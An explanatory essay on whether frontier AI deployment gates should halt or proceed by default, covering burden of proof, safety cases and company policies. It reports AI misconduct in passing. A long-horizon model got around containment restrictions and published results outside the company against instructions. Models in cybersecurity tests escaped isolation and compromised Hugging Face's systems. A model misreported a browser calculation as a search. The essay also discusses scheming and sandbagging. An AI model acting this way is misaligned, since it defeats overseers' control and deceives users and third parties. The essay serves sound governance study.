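# Default halt and default proceed in AI deployment gates

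## What a deployment gate is and what its default decides

A deployment gate is a point at which someone may stop an AI model before more people use it, either within the company that built it or among the public. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems, run several such gates, and governments have begun to add others. Each gate needs a rule for when nobody reaches a clear decision. Under a default halt, the model advances only once someone gives positive reasons for advancing it, while under a default proceed, it advances unless someone with the power to stop it objects.

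Either rule can lead to mistakes. A false release lets through a model that is too dangerous, and a false stop holds back one that is safe enough. Which default is less harmful depends on how much harm each mistake causes and on how well tests distinguish the two kinds of model. But the word "default" covers several choices, and it is hard to compare the two designs without considering each choice separately.

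### From training to public release

After training a model, developers usually let their own staff use it, often give a limited group of outsiders access, and then release it to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's practice, follows much the same order, from research in closed computing environments to internal and then external deployment.

A gate can stand at any of these steps. In September 2026 OpenAI argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. This requirement would put a gate inside training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that comes before staff use. The last gate, before general release, is the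 one outsiders notice. Anthropic shut it in November 2026 when it paused general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason to take the gate before staff use seriously, even though the model stays inside the company. A model that an AI company's staff use heavily could have the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains later models, or the evidence people use to judge those models' safety.

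The evidence at a gate comes largely from model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Most frontier developers tie these tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The safeguards include training the model to refuse such requests, filtering its answers, checking who its users are, and protecting its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research group METR, found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions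 under which they would halt deployment.

Evaluations usually measure proxies for a danger rather than the danger itself. Under OpenAI's framework, a low score can therefore help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later reveal more. So even a well-run test can be inconclusive, supporting neither a strong argument that risk is low nor a strong argument that it is high.

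### Four features of a gate

A gate's designer has to settle what happens if nobody decides, who bears the burden of proof, what standard of proof applies, and who makes the decision. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be.

A gate's rule for silence is separate from its burden of proof, although a default halt usually puts the burden on the developer and a default proceed usually puts it on the objector. Suppose a model can't be released until a panel votes, but the panel must approve it unless critics show that it is dangerous. The model is held if the panel never meets, but released if the panel meets and finds the evidence balanced. Or suppose a model is released on Friday unless a reviewer objects, but any objection obliges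 the developer to show that the model is safe. Silence then leads to release, but once someone has objected, doubt leads to a halt. Calling either arrangement a "default halt" or a "default proceed" without further detail would mislead, because each combines elements of both.

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute over a disabled child's schooling, the U.S. Supreme Court left the burden of proof "where it usually falls, upon the party seeking relief". This rule does not apply neatly to AI deployment, because a developer who asks for permission and a safety reviewer who asks for a stop are both seeking something. Someone has to decide beforehand which of them counts as the party seeking relief.

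Standards vary a good deal. Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" that particular catastrophes are unlikely, but says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. xAI's policy, as excerpted by METR, sets a numerical standard in one area. It accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. A numerical standard leaves less to argue about when the decision is made, but it is only as good as the benchmark. The standard can also matter more than the default. A gate that halts by default but has an undemanding standard may well let through more models than a gate that proceeds by default but has reviewers who object at the first sign of trouble.

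The people who review the evidence often don't make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, then inform the board. But if their case relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models, they need explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the board doesn't respond, the decision therefore stands in the ordinary case but is blocked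 when it relies heavily on marginal risk.

Many policies also contain an earlier default, which decides how a company classifies a model when it cannot tell whether the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind releases a model externally only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whether this works as a default halt depends on the earlier default, because the safety case concerns the thresholds that the model "has reached". If doubtful cases count as below the threshold, the strict part of the procedure never begins. OpenAI's framework addresses such cases, and the company has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. Doubt then leads to stronger safeguards but does not by itself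 stop the release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Google DeepMind's framework for requiring a review without clearly committing to pause development when safeguards fall short. The paper calls for an explicit commitment, so that as little as possible is left to judgment when the decision is made.

### When the default settles the outcome

Sometimes the relevant test does not exist, and developers differ on whether that is a reason to stop. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to halting further development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not treat a missing test for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, as a reason to stop. It describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than evaluations beforehand.

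Even when a test exists, its result may be inconclusive or arrive too late. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since the release of GPT-4. The less time a company allows for testing, the more often results will arrive after they are needed.

Experts may disagree about what a result means. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from within the company, under protocols that include dispute resolution. Such a procedure still needs a rule about whether to hold the model back during a dispute. A reviewer may also not reply, perhaps because they are overworked or absent, or because each reviewer assumes another is handling it.

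Outside these situations the default matters much less. If the evidence clearly shows that a model is safe enough, the developer deploys it under either rule, because the approver will accept that evidence under a default halt and nobody has grounds to object under a default proceed. If the evidence clearly shows danger, the approver refuses under a default halt and the objector objects under a default proceed. This assumes that the same evidence would exist under both rules, which is doubtful, because the party with the burden of proof has more reason to look for it.

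For comparison, judges at the U.S. Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to workers' claims for benefits, under which the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). At the hearing, a lawyer explained that the rule applied only when both sides had produced substantial evidence and the judge had found it equally probative, which the lawyer called "rare circumstances of evidentiary equipoise".

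The equivalent of an exact tie is probably more common at AI gates. Few outcomes produce an exact tie, whereas a rule that requires a strong argument leaves a wide range of evidence that is too weak to prove either safety or danger. The more demanding the standard, the wider that range and the more cases the default decides.

### An inconclusive result two days before launch

A hypothetical company plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. The model crosses the company's biology threshold if it doubles a novice's success at laboratory tasks that stand in for making a pathogen. On Tuesday the testing team reports on a trial with 40 volunteers, half of whom had the model's help. That half completed 1.5 times as many tasks as the others. With so few people, the plausible range runs from 0.9 to 2.5 times, so the model may give no help or may be well above the threshold.

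Under a default halt, the head of safety must approve the release, based on a strong argument that the model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient. On Tuesday the launch team has to support that argument, either by recruiting more volunteers or by adding filters to the model's biology answers and testing them. On Wednesday the head of safety has to read the team's case and rule on it. If she is travelling and does not answer, the model stays with staff, so the launch team has good reason to keep calling her. Noon on Thursday passes without a release, and nobody has to step in to prevent one. The following week someone has to arrange a larger trial, or a model that may be safe can sit unused for months.

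Under default proceed, the launch team can carry on as planned. On Tuesday, the testing team has to get the result to someone who can object. If nobody reads the report, the countdown continues. On Wednesday, the head of safety has to decide whether to object, and she now bears the burden of proof. She can't meet it with these figures, because the best estimate is below the threshold. If she says nothing, or objects and fails to persuade, the model is released at noon on Thursday, possibly without anyone's signature. The larger trial can still take place the following week, but the launch no longer depends on it, and a bad result would mean withdrawing a product that people already use.

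Changes to the other features can reverse both outcomes. If the default-halt company requires only that the model is more likely than not below the threshold, the head of safety can approve it on Wednesday based on the same best estimate. If the default-proceed company lets her delay any launch for a week without giving reasons, she may well do so. A clearer trial result would have made the choice of default almost irrelevant. Both companies would launch with a range of 0.9 to 1.1 and stop with a range of 3 to 5, as long as the head of safety reads the report and acts on it.

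### Four forms of gate

The standard form of default halt is prior approval, which means a model can't be released until someone approves it. The developer itself can give that approval. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also excerpts, companies that sign agree to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks from a model are acceptable.

The remaining forms are versions of default proceed, and they differ in how much time and information an objector gets. With notification and a waiting period, the developer tells a reviewer about the model and waits a fixed time, after which the model may advance if nobody has objected. Suppose the invented company had given notice 28 days before its biology result, under a 30-day rule. The reviewer would have two days left to consider the most important evidence in the file, unless the rule restarts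 the waiting period when new evidence arrives. A deadline for comments is different from a waiting period. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment publicly on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it, but the policy gives them no stated veto and does not make a release wait for their comments.

A bare right to object comes with no waiting period. A named person may stop the model at any time before release, but the developer may release it as soon as it is ready, so that person has to learn of the launch and react in time. The invented head of safety could hold this right and still be unable to use it if nobody had told her about Thursday's launch.

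With withdrawal after release, a model stays in use until someone removes it. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic would "de-deploy" a model and substitute a less capable one if it could put neither the required safeguards nor adequate interim measures in place. Withdrawal depends on people continuing to look for problems after launch. OpenAI undertakes to reassess a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, and to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. A developer can combine withdrawal with any other form of gate, and a company that requires approval before release may still need someone with the authority to withdraw the model afterward.

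## The case for halting unless safety is shown

People who favour a default halt want the developer to show that a model is safe enough before anyone uses it more widely. Wasil and co-authors named this demand in their 2024 paper *Affirmative safety*. Under their proposal, a regulator would list the kinds of risk that matter and set an acceptable level for each. The developer would have to show that its practices keep each risk below that level, and could not rely on "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger". Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, but they leave open whether these apply to a year, a model or a company. A developer could support its case with tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its inner workings, records of its training, and facts about the company itself, such as its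 security and emergency plans.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case, a document in which a developer would argue that a system is safe enough. Its starting assumption is that a system is unsafe unless someone makes that argument convincingly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that its existence establishes much less now that companies work under time pressure and AI can draft a coherent document. They want the decision-maker to demonstrate understanding too, for instance by predicting how the argument would change if one piece of evidence turned out to be weak.

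### Why put the burden on the developer

Much of the case rests on harms that nobody can repair. Older hazardous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that an AI-enabled biological weapon, or a loss of control over autonomous systems, might leave little opportunity to learn. This is a good reason for a default halt where the worst plausible outcome is irreparable, but a poor one where it is buggy code that a company can notice and fix after release.

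Advocates also worry about dangers that nobody has tested for. Under a default proceed, an objector needs evidence of danger, which won't exist if nobody has looked for it. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights, and Feynman warned that a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe may still cause one next time, unless people completely understand it. A default halt is meant to make that lack of understanding a reason to wait.

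A default halt protects against a danger only if the developer's safety case has to cover it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that has to show safety in only two categories can pass the gate without testing for a third danger. Someone therefore has to check the list of dangers as well as the developer's answers.

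Another argument for a default halt is that developers can produce the safety evidence most easily. Buhl and colleagues note that expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies, that developers learn about their models earlier than anyone else, and that some of what they know is hard to pass on even when they have to share it. There are also only a few such developers, and they can afford the work. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer who has helped investigate major accidents, makes a related point in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, her testimony on offshore drilling. She argues that companies should carry the main responsibility for safety, with regulators overseeing them, because companies can act on a hazard more directly. She makes an exception for industries whose companies are unable or unwilling to do this, which matters for AI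 because the developer that knows most about a model also has the most to gain from releasing it.

Finally, advocates appeal to precedent. Nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designer to show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and in several countries regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. Drug regulators likewise ask for evidence before a medicine goes on sale. But Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Numerical limits like the nuclear one also suit systems that engineers understand well, and nobody yet understands a frontier model that well.

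### From objective to evidence

A safety case has a scope, an objective, claims connected by an argument, and evidence. The invented company from the previous section, with its biology trial of 40 volunteers, can serve as an example.

The company first has to say what "safe enough" means. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The company also states the scope of its argument, or the conditions under which it holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers, and a monitoring system flags suspicious activity to staff. The case includes a margin for the improvement in the model's abilities expected over a year from better tools and prompts. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the company has to write a new case.

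Nobody can directly test for a one-in-ten-million chance, so the company breaks the objective into claims it can examine. Its main claim is that the model is unable to cause such an event, which specialists call an inability argument. The company supports this with a narrower claim for each danger. The biology claim is that the model does not double a novice's success at the laboratory tasks. The company then has to explain why a model below that threshold would also meet the objective. The evidence for the biology claim is the trial, perhaps with a report from outside testers.

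This case has two gaps. The trial's plausible range ran from 0.9 to 2.5 times, so it doesn't support the claim that the model falls short of doubling. Even a perfect trial would leave the argument incomplete, because nobody at the company has shown how "less than double" relates to one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer justify its thresholds as well as report that a model is below them.

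Inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm, stop working once models become capable enough. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards keep the model under control, that the model reliably behaves well, or that assessments by other AI systems show it is safe. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

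A safety case acts as a gate only when the developer must wait to release a system until someone with the power to refuse has accepted the case. Without that requirement, a regulator might collect safety cases purely for information, or a court might read one after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent.

Outsiders can't always tell whether this is so. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and different co-authors examined a case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They also noticed a provision in the model's documentation. If a model stays below an early-warning level for some dangerous ability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test stay below the corresponding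 threshold too, which makes proceeding the default until that test.

### Acceptable risk in place of proof

Advocates of a default halt ask for acceptable risk, not proof of safety. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so a rule demanding proof would amount to a ban. Buhl and colleagues write that evidence rarely establishes a claim with certainty. It gives some reason to believe the claim, which can be overridden by a "defeater", the field's term for a reason to doubt. Engineers make the same kind of argument about aircraft and reactors, and regulators still license them.

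The reply answers the literal objection, but strict numerical limits would still be hard to verify by testing. Even if testers could observe the harm itself, they would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. No trial with volunteers comes near that number, so developers would have to rely mainly on argument to show that they meet a limit like those in *Affirmative safety*. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as a qualitative statement that the risk is acceptable or a capability threshold as a proxy for acceptable risk. Looser objectives make the rule workable but give up much of the rigour that made the comparison with nuclear power attractive. If a regulator kept the strict numbers, the most capable models might be delayed for years. Some advocates would accept that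 delay because they think a developer who cannot show that a model is safe enough should not release it.

### Precaution and the risks of holding back

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental law that resembles a default halt. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that when people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argued that a principle this strong "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. A regulator who must avoid every unproven risk may neither allow an activity nor forbid it. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and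 they neglect the side effects of regulation.

A model that a company holds back at a deployment gate might have found flaws in hospital software before attackers did. Safety cases usually cover the risks of releasing a model but not those of withholding it.

Narrower versions of the principle avoid the paralysis. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and it states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But Sunstein notes in an earlier article for the Cato Institute, *Paralyzing Principle*, that only the strong version of the principle reverses the burden of proof, so the Rio wording can't justify a default halt by itself. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, does put the burden on whoever proposes an activity, but it does so for any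 threat of harm to health or the environment.

Affirmative safety combines the first kind of rule's limit on severity with the second kind's burden of proof. It covers only highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole, and its thresholds allow some risk. The combination is coherent because a regulator applying it would know what to do in each case. Whether it is wise depends on whether the harms of release are larger and harder to undo than the harms of delay. Sunstein himself thought it made sense to spend resources on preventing a small chance of disaster.

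A safety case can also take some account of the harm caused by delay. Buhl and colleagues mention that the usual objective for a self-driving car is to be at least as safe as a human driver, a comparison that includes the accidents that happen without the new system. It is much harder to say what a frontier model should be compared with.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson thinks companies should be responsible for safety, but she distrusts the documents in which they argue that they have achieved it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out her criticisms. The main one is confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached and tend to ignore the rest. An engineer assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. She also objects that companies often write the case after they have finished the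 system, when it can no longer affect the design, and that they treat it as paperwork. A default halt could make these problems worse because it assigns the writing to the people who most want approval.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a completed safety case that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. In her MIT Energy Initiative testimony, Leveson cites the review as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a culture of safety on paper. Hawkins stresses Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. The two readings are compatible, since the careless case reassured people who might otherwise have kept looking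 for dangers that a careful case might have caught.

Specialists who defend safety cases take the charge of bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) deny that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

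All the remedies require someone to argue the other side. In Hawkins's method, the top claim is a proposal to test. After writing each level of the argument, the team must look for challenges before continuing. Some challenges are direct counter-evidence, such as a novice who did make a pathogen with the model's help. Others concern the reasoning, for example that the laboratory tasks are a poor stand-in for making a pathogen. An independent reviewer then examines the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) propose that developers record every defeater they find and how they dealt with it, and state the doubts that remain. Leveson herself suggests that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. These precautions are sensible, but the support for them comes more from engineers' judgment than from measurements of how much bias they remove.

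### What recent studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, shows how far company policies were from affirmative safety. SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without waiting for new science.

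Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This is a serious gap for a default halt, because a safety case has no objective to meet without a stated tolerance. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

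Much of the published work on AI safety cases tries to justify a finished model on the grounds that the developer tested it and found no problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this work with long-standing practice in safety engineering, where engineers build a safety case from the start of a project and use it to shape the design. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests are one part of the argument. Relying on tests of a finished model comes close to accepting the "absence of clear evidence of danger" that Wasil and co-authors wanted to rule out. A company could require a safety case for every release and still be letting models through because nobody had found anything wrong.

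The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is the most detailed test of a real example. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

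The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found problems at every level. It did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also doubted that causing severe harm requires great skill at concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If an accidental change can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate one might not need exceptional stealth.

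The reviewers then rated how strongly the test results supported the claims, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks these abilities in actual use, which is the claim that matters for a gate, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the standard suited to a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended if the safety case was meant as research. It also attributes the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

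Barrett and colleagues then tested the case in a role-play. A team of four spent 12 weeks as staff of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted the company's programmers to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, and the company required a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million from faults in the agent's code. The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case as one component of its own, as engineers often do with purchased parts. It found defeaters it could not resolve and gave up on approving the agent for general use.

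The team then narrowed the proposal to the product development group and designed extra controls, but it had little evidence that the controls would work. It eventually replaced the decision to deploy with the less critical decision of whether to invest in further controls and in gathering the evidence a later deployment would need. The burden of proof gave the team a reason to redesign the system and start collecting evidence, as advocates of a default halt hope it will. But Barrett led both the review and the trial, so the trial is not an independent check on the review's conclusions. The four participants also had no customers waiting and no rival about to launch.

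## The case for proceeding unless danger is shown

People who favour a default proceed start from the customers waiting for a model, though nobody in the RobotCorp role-play was waiting for the coding agent. They want anyone who would hold a model back to show first that it is dangerous. Libertarian writers, AI developers and academic researchers have all defended parts of this view, but they disagree about how far to take it.

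### Four versions of the position

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues for permissionless innovation, under which people may generally try out new technologies and business models without asking permission first. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that lawmakers should treat innovations as "innocent until proven guilty", and that critics should have to prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis. Courts, product recalls and consumer protection law would deal with most harms after they happen.

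Thierer would impose the strictest precautions only for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test and most AI does not. If the "or" means that any one of these properties is enough, the exception covers a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the harm would be catastrophic even if it is unlikely. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes a narrower exception, for technologies that pose "a concrete, near-term threat", and few models with inconclusive test results would qualify.

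The philosopher Max More developed the proactionary principle out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted technological progress. More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. It requires decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and to arrange to revisit each decision once conditions may have changed. It allows restrictions to be considered only if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable, which conflicts with the proposal by Wasil and colleagues to hold back a model over very small chances of catastrophe. It prioritises irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also more certain threats over less certain ones, so it offers little guidance about a small chance of an irreparable disaster.

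Iterative deployment is the doctrine that developers should release gradually more capable models and use what they learn from each one to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the company's earlier belief that AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Under that belief, OpenAI considered caution with weak models good practice, and it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects steady progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had helped to make. The doctrine therefore depends on the prediction that each model will be similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over.

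In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They write that slowing down can provide valuable time, but that keeping things as they are becomes an obstacle when it is a goal in itself. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Unlike Thierer, who wants to do without prior approval in most cases, they want to reform the institutions that give it. For example, they ask whether drug testing could be faster, which would keep the approval step and shorten the wait. They defend no particular rule for gates, and someone who favours a default halt could accept much of their argument. Resilience takes time to build, however,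 and a default proceed does not guarantee that time.

### The people who lose from delay

An approver usually hears about a harmful release, because the people it harmed can complain, sue or talk to reporters. But a patient who would have recovered with a tool that was never released probably doesn't know it. An approver who hears about only one kind of mistake has reason to become stricter over time, even if false stops do more harm. Econlib (2007), an economics website, drew a similar lesson from More's principle, that missing out on unseen progress is as much a loss as the losses people do see.

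Kapoor and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. Every month of delay allows crashes that the cars would have avoided. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* predicts wider losses, including fewer services, higher prices and slower economic growth, if innovators generally need permission.

However, a gate often only delays a benefit, and people lose less from the delay if they already have a slightly older model. If a company holds a new model for a month, its customers lose a month of the improvement. This may matter a great deal to a hospital looking for flaws in its software, but hardly at all to someone drafting emails. Delay does the most harm where the old alternative is bad and the new model is much better, and there is unusually good evidence on both points for self-driving cars.

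The victims of a false release can be just as invisible. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses fossil fuel production, where companies gain from acting sooner and do not bear the full burden of the contamination. Similarly, people who would catch an engineered disease may not be customers of the company whose model helped make it, and they have no more say in the release decision than patients waiting for a cure.

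### Faults that appear in use

Thierer argues that regulators who review a product in advance will worry about harms that never come and miss harms that nobody expected. People discover some problems only through experience and make better products by learning from their mistakes, a process that a default halt interrupts.

For example, Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool performed well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The example also supports halting by default, because a trial in a few independent hospitals before general sale might have exposed the same fault.

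OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that could work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff found during limited internal use that the model sometimes worked around restrictions meant to contain it, which earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones the safeguards missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since.

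One of these failures had an unplanned benefit. The model used a public site to publish a technique for training small language models, although staff had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record entries in a public contest cite the technique, and together they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Closing the submission did not stop outsiders from using the technique, which would have been much worse if the model had published something dangerous.

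This experience supports a small, closely watched first stage, but not necessarily a default proceed, because a default-halt gate can allow such a stage while keeping the model from the public. OpenAI's staff could pause the model because few people had it. The lessons came from people using the model, and this didn't require general release.

Developers can also get some of the benefits of real use before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations with an older model, removing its last reply, having the new model write another, and counting how often the new replies are bad. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared their predictions with what happened after release.

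In that period the researchers identified one new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. The simulation would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The comparison method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across the releases studied, the simulation's typical estimate of a behaviour's frequency was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around tenfold.

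These results weaken the claim that only release can reveal faults, at least for common faults in conversations like earlier ones, but they don't refute it. The conversations came from models that people were already using, and people may use a more capable model differently. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. After release, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times a day.

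Release is very good at revealing rare faults, but only after they occur. Learning from use therefore works only if people can survive and repair the errors. Somebody also has to notice them, and a user who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it.

Even tests can harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for revising policy in light of experience, and describes an incident from the company's own cybersecurity tests. Models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part in the tests. A gate before public release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI now describes full safety cases for frontier training as an "aspirational north star", so the best-known advocate of learning from deployment now wants some affirmative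 evidence beforehand.

### Demands for proof that never end

Thierer quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who observed that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can never act. Advocates of a default halt answer that they ask for acceptable risk, not certainty. But demands for evidence of acceptable risk can also go on indefinitely, because every test leaves some question open and a reviewer who fears blame can always ask for another test. The reviewer could justify that request for any model by citing OpenAI's own statement that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

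Requirements may also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Thierer cites a 2017 survey in which the consulting firm Deloitte found that 68% of U.S. federal regulations had not changed since they were adopted. A test that made sense for one generation of models could remain compulsory long after it stopped measuring anything useful.

An approver can limit the problem without changing the default. It can publish the standard in advance, promise an answer by a fixed date, and give reasons for any further request. Following More's rule about revisiting decisions would also help.

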